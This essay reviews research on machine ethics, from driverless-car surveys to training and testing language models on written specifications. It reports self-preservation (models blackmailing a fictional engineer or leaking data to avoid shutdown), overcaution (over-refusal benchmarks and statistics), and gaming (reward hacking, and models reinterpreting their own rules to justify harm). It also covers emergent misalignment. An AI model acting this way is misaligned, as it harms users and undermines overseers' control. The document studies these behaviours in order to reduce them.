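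Together, the studies make a good case against using the survey's weights for sex or status. The evidence on age is mixed. The preference for humans over pets looks solid, but Bigman and Gray didn't ask about it.

Their objection also applies to the dog and the squirrel. Suppose 60% of respondents would put the dog first, while the other 40% think a car should treat the two animals alike. If the second group has to choose and splits evenly, the survey shows 60 + 20 = 80% for the dog. The program then calculates the same difference of 1.39 as it would if 80% actually preferred the dog. A third answer, "It should make no difference", would distinguish the two cases.

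### Whose verdicts, and whether they are right

The Moral Machine's visitors chose to take part. Awad and colleagues describe them as similar to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars, and warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive. Statistical reweighting can correct for too many young men in a sample, but it can't make up for the missing answers of people who never heard of the site.

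A smaller group may be better if its members know the subject. A charity in Pittsburgh that redistributes surplus food used a voting system like the one for cars. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom compared up to 100 pairs. The models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. It is harder to identify an equivalent group for decisions about animals on the road, because the animals can't vote and pet owners, farmers, cyclists and passengers all have a stake.

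Even a perfectly representative sample of people could make wrong judgments, as the philosopher John Harris objected in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He accused the researchers of treating the public's preferences as moral permission to program cars to act on them. In his view, a majority's preference that one person should die instead of another doesn't give anyone permission to arrange it. He also thought the researchers greatly overestimated what driverless cars can do.

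The researchers had not gone quite that far. They wrote that the public's preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy", and that policymakers need not let cars favour children or executives. Their case for the survey was mainly practical. If people reject the rules that govern driverless cars, they may refuse to buy the cars or share the road with them, and policymakers who override public opinion should know that they will have to explain why. These reasons justify carrying out a survey, but they only weakly support putting its weights into a car, as the voting system does.

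The kidney study partly guards against bad verdicts by asking which facts should count before asking anyone to choose between patients. Most participants rejected race, for example, so the patients' descriptions left it out. But this safeguard is also a survey, so it would not have worked in a society where most people thought race should count. Singer's worry about programmers biased towards humans and their pets applies to respondents too, and if he is right, a survey would reproduce that bias more accurately than any programmer could.

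### The case for learning from the bottom up

The case for bottom-up learning starts with the difficulty top-down designers have in stating what matters. Noothigattu and colleagues think a machine does not need such a statement if it learns what people would choose. They cite a suggestion that the combined view of many people may even be better than any one person's, because individual moral mistakes cancel out.

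Learned weights also have the advantage of giving an answer for every combination of recorded features. Supporters of reinforcement learning go further and argue that it avoids the limits shared by all top-down approaches. A program that keeps receiving feedback can adjust to cases its designers never imagined.

Despite these advantages, people still make many of the decisions in advance. Researchers chose the nine factors and 20 characters in the Moral Machine. In the systems built on it, they chose to add up the weights and count every voter equally. With a reinforcement learner, somebody has to decide what earns a reward. If the feedback about a fox comes after the car has hit it, the program learns no sooner than a designer could write a patch. Combining many people's judgments cancels out only the mistakes they make independently. If most respondents forget that foxes can suffer, adding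 more respondents won't help.

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. Designers would add legal and ethical principles as they work them out, and the machine would use the learned model when the principles don't settle a case. The car would then always reach a decision, though its decision about an animal the survey didn't include might be little better than a guess.

### Learning verdicts from text

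A program that learns from written descriptions doesn't need a fixed list of features. The person describing a case can mention that a fox is limping or that a child is calling the rabbit's name.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented an early test of this idea, the ETHICS dataset. It contains more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. In the well-being part, a language model learns to give the more pleasant of two situations a higher score, using the same logistic formula as for the dog and the squirrel. On everyday morality, one of the better models judged about 90% of ordinary test cases correctly, but only about 63% of a harder set of cases that had misled other models. The researchers deliberately left out cases on which people disagreed, so even a perfect score would not show much about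 how well a model judges disputed cases, such as whether to swerve for a dog.

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, gave a moral verdict on any situation a user typed in. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments, and human raters agreed with about 92% of its verdicts on test cases. It handled some changes of context well. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as acceptable, and killing one to please your child as wrong.

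Members of the public quickly found worse answers. For example, Delphi approved of committing genocide if it made everybody happy. The phrase "makes everybody happy" probably outweighed "genocide" because it usually appears in descriptions of good actions. The error resembles the one about the doctor and the dog, where considerations that usually matter led to an absurd answer. Delphi's 92% score didn't reveal this error because the test cases were similar to the training data.

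Talat, Blix and colleagues objected to the project itself in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), arguing that Delphi presented the averaged opinions of crowd workers as if they were moral truths. Harris made a similar complaint about the Moral Machine. Delphi's makers described it as a research prototype and warned people not to use it for advice.

General-purpose language models can give reasons and answer follow-up questions, so they have since made specialised systems like Delphi largely unnecessary. In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly higher than advice from the philosopher who writes The New York Times' ethics column. This shows that people found the advice convincing, but not that it was right.

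### Exchange rates between lives

Researchers can also put a language model in the respondent's place and infer weights from its choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then fitted a score to each outcome with a bell-curve model similar to the one for the Moral Machine's voters.

Some of the outcomes involved saving different numbers of people from different countries. For each country, the researchers fitted a line

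*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of people saved, *a* is how much the score rises with the number, and *b* is the score for saving one person. The *exchange rate* between two countries is the ratio of lives at which the scores are equal. By this measure, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. Asked directly, the same model might deny valuing people differently by nationality.

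Varying the number of lives is better than reading values off the odds, since it estimates the point where the model is indifferent. But the results are sensitive to the slope, *a*. If *a* is 1 for both countries and one has a *b* that is 2.3 higher, the exchange rate is exp(2.3), or about 10. If *a* is 0.5, the same gap gives exp(4.6), or about 100. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives will therefore appear to have extreme exchange rates, even if it has only a mild preference between the countries.

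The questions also had no option to say that all lives count equally, so Bigman and Gray's objection applies here. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. This removes one source of error but doesn't show what a model would choose if it could decline to rank the groups. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in how researchers present a question can greatly alter the cultural values a model appears to have.

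Mazeika and colleagues argue that the choices are too consistent to be noise, and that larger models are more consistent than smaller ones. This is good evidence of a pattern in the answers, but it doesn't show whether a model would act on that pattern. Testing that would require giving the model something to allocate, such as places in a clinic, without drawing attention to the comparison. The finding about Japan and the United States also concerns a model from 2024, and later models may have quite different exchange rates or no stable ones.

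## Training language models on rules, values and reasons

If GPT-4o really values one life in Japan as much as ten in the United States, it learned that preference in training, along with most of its other behaviour, and presumably nobody at OpenAI chose it. Developers write specifications for their language models, but a model has no entry for Japan that they could correct. They have to turn the specifications into training material and then find out what the model learned from it.

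### From a document to a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In *fine-tuning*, its developers train it further on a smaller set of examples, usually conversations with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for its better answers.

A written specification can affect all of these stages. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, it explained that Claude uses the document to produce training material for future models. This material includes texts that help a model learn the constitution's contents, conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

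*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how such rankings work. One model writes two answers to a question, and a feedback model judges which answer better fits a written principle. A *preference model* learns to score answers from many of these judgments. Reinforcement learning then rewards the assistant for answers that score highly.

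This method conveys the principle to the model only through many verdicts on particular answers. As with the verdicts on the dog and the squirrel, more than one lesson can fit them. Suppose every training conversation with an upset user ends with advice to see a therapist. The model might learn to care about users, who in these cases needed a therapist. It might instead learn to mention therapists whenever someone is sad, or to end difficult conversations quickly. Any of these lessons would produce the same answers in training.

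### What a narrow rule might teach

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues describe how training a model on a narrow rule could go wrong. If Anthropic trained Claude to suggest a professional whenever a conversation turned to feelings, even in the occasional conversation where that wouldn't help the person, Claude might come to see itself as caring more about "covering myself than meeting the needs of the person" it is talking to. That trait could affect conversations that have nothing to do with emotions.

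A user whose cat has been run over may only want to talk about it. A kind friend would listen, while someone worried about being blamed would recommend a counsellor and leave it there. If training rewards that recommendation, a model trained on millions of conversations may associate it with other things people worried about blame do, and start giving evasive answers to questions about medicine or tax.

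The dog rule can make the car do the wrong thing when there is a dog in the road, but it has no effect on how the car parks. A rule that a language model learns through training, however, might change its behaviour in cases the rule doesn't cover.

Anthropic responds by explaining its rules. Its previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, but the company now thinks that to cope with new situations, a model has to understand why its developers want certain behaviour. It keeps a few fixed limits for cases where predictability matters most. The claim about professional help is a hypothesis, which Askell and colleagues present as part of their "present understanding" without reporting an experiment on that rule.

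The opposite hypothesis is also plausible. Values may be too vague and flexible to constrain a model in new situations, whereas fuller and more explicit rules cover more of them (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026, *Model Spec Midtraining*). A proponent could say that the rule about professional help is simply a bad rule, and that it should also have required the model to recommend help if the user mentions suicide, listen if the user only wants to be heard, and not repeat advice the user has already turned down.

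### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI relies more on explicit rules in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the document contains a fairly small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that users and developers cannot override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. A *chain of command* determines which instruction applies when instructions from OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a hard rule forbids the model from helping. If a user asks the model to make fun of them, the request generally overrides the default against abuse.

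OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It argues that if models decided which instructions to obey according to what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for a great many people. It also wants outsiders to be able to tell whether a surprising behaviour is a fault or intended. A third reason is that some models can't reliably work out the right behaviour from a general principle. OpenAI concedes that this matters less as models improve, but points out that intelligence alone doesn't determine how a model should trade off values against each other.

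The two companies' documents have a lot in common. The Model Spec also contains considerations for a model to weigh and short examples. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should help without first demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI doubts that rules can express everything that matters, and Anthropic sets some fixed limits. A clearer difference is that Anthropic writes mainly for Claude and OpenAI mainly for people.

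Both companies also accept that training may not produce a model that matches what they have written. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence that narrow training can broadly change a model comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that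 conflicts with what the developers intended.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly identical flawed code, presented as material for a computer security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The difference probably came from what the context implied about why someone would write the code. This fits Anthropic's hypothesis that the apparent reason for an action affects what the model learns. But supplying flawed code without warning is clearly bad behaviour, and a well-meant rule about professional help may not have a comparable effect.

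A model trained only on bad code may learn to be careless in general, because confining the bad behaviour to code requires learning a limit as well as the behaviour itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which compared the narrow and general solutions for efficiency and stability and found that the general one was much easier to learn.

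Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a model on risky financial advice and varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. No training run taught the model the advice as well while making it behave much better elsewhere. They tested only one model and one kind of bad advice, so a narrower solution may exist that they could not find with this method.

Nadaf offers a possible explanation for why the general change is easy. He had a model read the same text twice, first after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and then after one describing the speaker as careful. The two instructions produced different patterns in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Across four unrelated subjects, the differences between the two patterns overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where random patterns would overlap by less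 than 0.001. The model seems to have had a general representation of a reckless speaker before anyone trained it on bad advice.

Nadaf then removed this pattern from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. When he added the pattern to a model that had not received the bad training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. These results suggest that fine-tuning used an existing representation instead of building a new one for each subject. But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so Nadaf did not produce a model that gave bad advice on only one subject.

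Two results give good reason for caution about emergent misalignment. In Nadaf's own test of flawed code, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers slightly more often (4.5% to 8.0%) than models trained on the ordinary version (1.8% to 5.2%), the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. He used a different and fairly small model, which may explain the difference. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. The length of the answers in the data largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately.

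Harmless habits can spread too. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors in a chatbot that was using a "nerdy" persona, and the chatbot began to mention goblins in other conversations. This led them to test when a habit spreads. They trained two models on four habits, including mentioning goblins and flattering the user, and paired each habit with 15 different instructions about who the model should be, which gave 120 fine-tuned models.

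The habit tended to spread to conversations with other instructions if the original instruction left the model close to its usual self, but less so if it made the model behave like a very different character. The correlation between how far the instruction moved the model from its usual character and how narrowly the habit was confined was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. This is a problem for a rule about professional help, because a company would presumably teach it to the model's usual assistant character, where habits are more likely to spread.

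Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread by adding a penalty during training for departing from the answers of a reference persona. In one experiment, models trained without the penalty learned to exploit flaws in the scoring and did so in 42% to 55% of cases. With the penalty, they did so in at most 0.2% of cases under every instruction tested, and they still became more accurate at the task. If this works on large commercial models, a developer might be able to teach a narrow rule without changing much else.

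### One general principle or many specific ones

In 2023, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model could learn good behaviour from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They trained one preference model on this principle and another on specific principles against five traits: risk-seeking, an insistence on having an identity, and stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication.

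The general principle worked slightly less well against the traits that the specific principles targeted. But it was better at detecting ordinary harmful answers than a preference model trained on human judgments. People rated an assistant trained on it almost as helpful and harmless as one trained on more specific principles about harm. Only the largest models could generalise from such a short instruction, and specific principles still gave finer control. Kundu and colleagues concluded that both kinds of principle were useful. They mostly measured models' stated preferences, which may differ from how the models would act.

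A short principle also leaves most of the moral decisions to the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that a model will work out what "good for humanity" means from its training data, and may favour the perspectives best represented there. This bias is hard to detect before people use the model. The principle mentions only humanity, so a model applying it to the fox in the road would have to get its view of foxes from elsewhere.

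### The cheese experiment

Kundu and colleagues varied how specific a model's principles were. Li and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, instead varied the reasons a model learned for its behaviour. They trained two copies of the same small language model on different sets of documents about how it should behave. Both sets described the same taste in cheese, but one explained it by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things.

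The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, which expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. None of these conversations gave either value as the reason. When asked about other subjects, the copy that had read about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the copy that had read about America gave more pro-American answers on economic and cultural questions. Models that had read the documents but had not been trained on the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

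This approach could help the designer with the dog and the squirrel. So far, the designer has had to add a fox or a rabbit to the examples to show a learning program whether size or being a pet mattered. The cheese experiment suggests that a language model can also use a written explanation, if it learns the explanation first.

Cheese is an easy case because the model has no incentive to act against its preference. Li and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. They wrote a specification that explained, among other things, how a fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The training examples were ordinary conversations in which the model had no emails to manage and no chance to prevent its replacement by doing harm.

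| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Both Qwen models come from Alibaba, so the method isn't limited to Claude. Models that had read the documents also needed 10 to 60 times fewer example conversations to do equally well. But with up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents. Both versions then rarely did anything harmful, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

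### Rules, subrules and reasons

Li and colleagues also tested the two hypotheses about rules against each other. They wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, one divided each rule into many subrules, and one explained the reasons behind each rule. The versions with subrules and with reasons were equally long, and all three used the same amount of training data.

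Both additions improved the models' behavior overall, which gave each hypothesis some support. The researchers also measured what they called policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

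Reasons would plausibly help here. For example, an email agent with a rule to protect company data could claim, when it is about to be replaced, that the rule requires it to lock out the manager who is replacing it. That interpretation is hard to defend if the specification explains that the rule exists to protect customers and the company. A subrule could also forbid locking out managers, but only if its author had thought of that case.

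The advantage of reasons over subrules was large for Qwen2.5-32B but only two percentage points for Qwen3-32B, because there was little misuse to begin with. The result also depends on how well the researchers wrote each version, and better subrules might have closed the gap. All three versions contained the core rules, so the experiment supports explaining rules to a model but doesn't show that a developer could leave the rules out.

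The researchers work with Anthropic, and their result supports the approach Anthropic had already chosen. This makes replication by other groups more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the result, especially since the researchers reported that subrules worked too.

### Teaching Claude Why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work to improve Claude's training after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The tests mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and three invented scenarios, in which it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took the harmful action 22% of the time on average.

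The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test. In each, an assistant could have reached its goal by unethical means but did not. The researchers were surprised that this training reduced the rate only to 15%.

They then produced new answers to the same kind of scenario, giving the model that wrote them an extra instruction, for instance to think carefully about its role and to respect rules and human decisions. They deleted this instruction before training a model on the answers. In these answers, the assistant still refused to do anything unethical, but it now explained its values instead of simply ignoring the opportunity. Training on the best set of these answers cut the rate to about 3%.

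| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios close to the test | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

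A token is a word or part of a word. In the last row, the training data no longer resembled the test. A user described a dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm, and the assistant gave careful advice but faced no dilemma itself and took no action. Training on these conversations still worked as well as training on about 28 times as much text from scenarios close to the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which matters because a good score on cases close to the training data can be misleading.

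Whether the reasons caused the improvement is less clear. To produce the advice, Claude wrote a draft and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no added training, so giving advice about ethical dilemmas was not enough in itself. But rewriting can change an answer's tone, caution and conclusion as well as its reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The instructions that produced the better answers to the test-like scenarios also encouraged deference to people, which could reduce blackmail whether or not the model explained itself.

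Kutasov and colleagues think a model does best when it learns both the principles and examples of the right behaviour. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, which lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. They say they can't fully explain why some of the methods work, and that they tested mainly two sizes of Claude. They don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

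As in the work by Li and colleagues, Anthropic was testing an approach it already favoured. But OpenAI has also reported evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the training examples. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training had not covered. However, they were rewarding traits and did not compare reasons with rules.

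### When other training conflicts with the explanation

A commercial model goes through a lot of training after it has learned its specification, and some of that training may weaken what it learned. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an early test from March 2026. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave well, and another copy on documents in which AIs behave badly. Both then learned to reason about mathematics and code. Afterwards, the copies still differed on questions that resembled the documents, but not consistently in realistic conversations or agentic tasks. In some tests, the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs behaved better.

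These documents told stories about AIs' choices rather than explaining a specification, and the researchers left out the usual safety training, so the result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's. It does show that what a model learns from documents can fade.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), a group outside the AI companies, tested explanations more directly in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships. They trained some models on documents about a charter of fair rules for choosing a crew, and others on documents about maximising profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later favoured different crews, the models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and those trained on the profit documents chose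 the profitable crew 92% of the time. This supports the main finding of the cheese experiment.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the right answer was to put profit above the charter. The models that had read about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time, though in conversation they still described it correctly and endorsed it about as often as before. A few careless examples could therefore undo a long explanation, and a developer would not discover the problem by asking the model about its values.

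Baines and colleagues also tested whether models follow rules that appear in their training documents but not in their fine-tuning examples. The examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The documents included stories about models following those two clauses, and the benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the stories with descriptions. A model trained on an explanation of a rule without examples is therefore likely to follow it only some of the time. The researchers ran most versions of the experiment only once, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used here.

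The most direct challenge to the importance of reasons comes from Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They wrote three constitutions for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and trained a separate copy on each. All three contained the same five rules, which required the model not to cause harm, to tell the truth, not to cheat on evaluations, to like some cheeses more than others and to favour America. One constitution gave no reason for the rules. Another stated that the model had to follow them because its constitution assigned them. The third based the first four rules on American interests.

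The models learned these reasons. When the researchers asked the models to explain a choice, the one with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the one with American values cited benefits to America. But the different reasons had little effect on behaviour. After further training that rewarded breaking some of the rules, the three models did about equally well on tests of harmfulness and honesty. They also argued about equally often that the rule against harm did not apply to a request, which is close to the policy misuse that Li and colleagues had reduced by adding reasons.

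One explanation is that the two experiments put the models under different kinds of pressure. The models in the earlier study faced a temptation, but their training hadn't rewarded them for giving in. Giving a model the reason for a rule may help it interpret the rule, but may not protect the rule from training that rewards breaking it. Kutasov and colleagues had also said they didn't expect their methods to protect against such training.

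The reasons were also very different. In the third constitution, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. A model could accept this reason for protecting a reputation and still see nothing wrong with a harm that nobody would trace to America. The experiment shows that giving a model some value as a reason isn't enough, but it doesn't test moral reasons such as concern for the people who would be hurt.

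Khursheed and colleagues used one fairly small model and trained it only once on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference. They had no obvious reason to want a negative result, since one of them works at Anthropic and the company supported the research. A fairer test of Anthropic's hypothesis would repeat the comparison with a constitution that bases its rules on concern for the people they protect.

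## Testing a specification on cases nobody listed

Designers can't write tests for cases that nobody has thought of. The next best thing is to test the specification on *held-out cases*, which are known cases that the designers set aside and don't use in design or training.

### Holding out whole kinds of case

Suppose the designer has 10,000 road scenes with dogs and squirrels, and a human verdict on each. The usual method is to train on 9,000 scenes chosen at random and test on the other 1,000, so nearly every test scene will closely resemble a training scene. If all the dogs are on leads, a program that has learned to brake for leads rather than dogs will pass the test.

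A more informative test is to design the specification using only dogs and squirrels, then try it on birds and livestock. Most birds fly off before a car reaches them, so braking hard for one usually puts people at risk needlessly. Hitting a cow can kill the people in the car, a danger the designer could ignore with squirrels. Sheep come in flocks, and if the dog's weight of 10 carries over to them, twenty sheep count for ten times as much as the risk to people from swerving. The designer should write down the right verdicts before running the test, because afterwards it is tempting to justify whatever the car did.

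In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested a language model in this way after training it to match its behaviour to its own description of how it handles requests. They trained on eight categories of request and held out two others, hate speech and vulnerable audiences, as well as two principles within the eight categories and 84 individual requests. The model became more consistent on everything held out. The two unseen categories provide the best evidence that it had learned something general, although language models scored its consistency.

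A kind of animal held out of the design can test it only once. If the car fails on sheep and the designer adds a weight for sheep, testing on sheep no longer shows how the car treats animals the designer didn't list. The next test needs another kind of animal, preferably one that resembles sheep less than goats do.

### Changing one feature at a time

The designer can't tell from a failure on sheep which feature caused it, but can test a single feature with a *minimal pair*, two cases that differ only in that feature. For example, the designer could show the car the same dog at the same distance, once with a lead and once without. If the car brakes only when there is a lead, its decision depends on the lead.

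A pair of cases that gets the same verdict twice is harder to learn from. Suppose a collar adds 0.4 to the weight given to an animal, and the expected harm from braking is 1, so the car brakes only for animals weighted above 1. It brakes for a dog whether the weight is 10 or 10.4, and continues for a squirrel at either 0.5 or 0.9. The collar changes the verdict only for an animal near the boundary, such as a rabbit that goes from 0.8 to 1.2. The designer should therefore choose pairs near the boundary or, if the software calculates scores, compare the scores directly.

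Minimal pairs also work on language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A model that refuses this request but explains how to "stop" the process is reacting to the word "kill".

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), researchers asked models to choose between a sure option and a gamble. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The decision was the same in both orders, so the wording must have triggered the refusals. The safety filter returned no reason for them, and the researchers could not investigate further.

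A system can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *SudoBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents refuse actions that the person asking has no authority to order. A language model reviewed 500 correct refusals and found that 71.8% cited the missing authority. Another 10% gave no relevant reason, and the rest were unclear. An agent that refuses for an unrelated reason may well obey the next unauthorised request. Even refusals that cite the missing authority are weaker evidence than a minimal pair, in which two requests differ only in whether the person has authority, because an agent can give a good reason that had no effect on its decision.

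### Looking for conflicts

Parts of a specification that work separately can still conflict. With a list of twenty exceptions, the designer can try to write an encounter for each of the 190 pairs in which both apply, such as a guide dog on a motorway. A language model's specification covers far more combinations than anyone could write by hand.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had language models write the cases. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and asked the models for user requests that would bring the two values in a pair into conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without any caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers also produced versions in which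 the user clearly favoured one of the values, for a total of more than 300,000 varied requests.

They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000.

If a specification clearly settles a case, models trained on it should give similar answers, so disagreement may point to a gap in the specification. To test this, researchers checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed public specification they could find at the time. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. They found that all five answers violated the spec on 9.7% of the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7%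 of those where they disagreed least.

When five quite different answers to a request all seem to break the rules, the rules are probably at fault. For example, the Model Spec requires models to assume the user has good intentions, but it also restricts dangerous information. If a request could serve either legitimate research or an attack, a model may break one of these requirements whether it answers or refuses.

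Disagreement between models doesn't reveal every conflict in a specification. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so a designer who looked only for disagreement would have missed this case. The researchers thought refusing followed the Model Spec's requirement for accuracy but broke its instruction to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion.

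The percentages are rough, because the judges often disagreed too. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, about a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, one judge approved the answer because it contained nothing false, while another thought leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. If one judge's objection is enough, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. The requests were also meant to cause conflicts, so neither figure estimates how often the models broke the Model Spec in ordinary use.

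A driverless-car company could adapt the method by training several versions of its software on the same specification and looking for simulated encounters where the versions act differently.

### Testing in both directions

A designer who tests a self-driving car for harm also needs cases where the right action is to drive on, such as a plastic bag in the road or a dog behind a fence. Without them, a specification that never lets the car leave the garage would pass every test. Pres and colleagues found that their models tended to describe every decision with the principle "be safe". If a model complies with every request in a test, such a vague principle fits its behaviour as well as a precise rule would.

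Refusing a harmless request is called *over-refusal*, and several benchmarks measure it. *FalseReject* (2025) contains 16,000 requests that look harmful but aren't, and it reports that over-refusal was common among the 29 models tested.

A model that refuses many requests isn't necessarily safe. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they gave harmful answers to harmful ones, and found almost no correlation between the two (−0.03). On one benchmark, Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests but still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. The corresponding rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.8% and 0.16%.

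*SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that generates new questions, instead found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a strong correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless questions. The two studies used different models and questions, so both results may be right, but a developer can't work out either error rate from the other.

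Having both rates also helps to diagnose the problem. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines them using a method from research on perception. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and *F* is the share of harmless ones it refuses, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. *d′* measures how well the refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. *c* shows where the model sets its threshold, with a lower value meaning more refusals.

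Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, so *d′* is about 3.3 and *c* is 0. If its developer lowers the refusal threshold until the model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and *d′* stays the same, it will also refuse about 17% of harmless ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the developer has to make the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The same applies to a car that misses some cats and brakes for too many plastic bags.

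In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful and harmless requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without any added instructions, the model avoided helping with 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the instructions Anthropic gives it on the Claude website, it avoided helping with 99.53% of the harmful requests but refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

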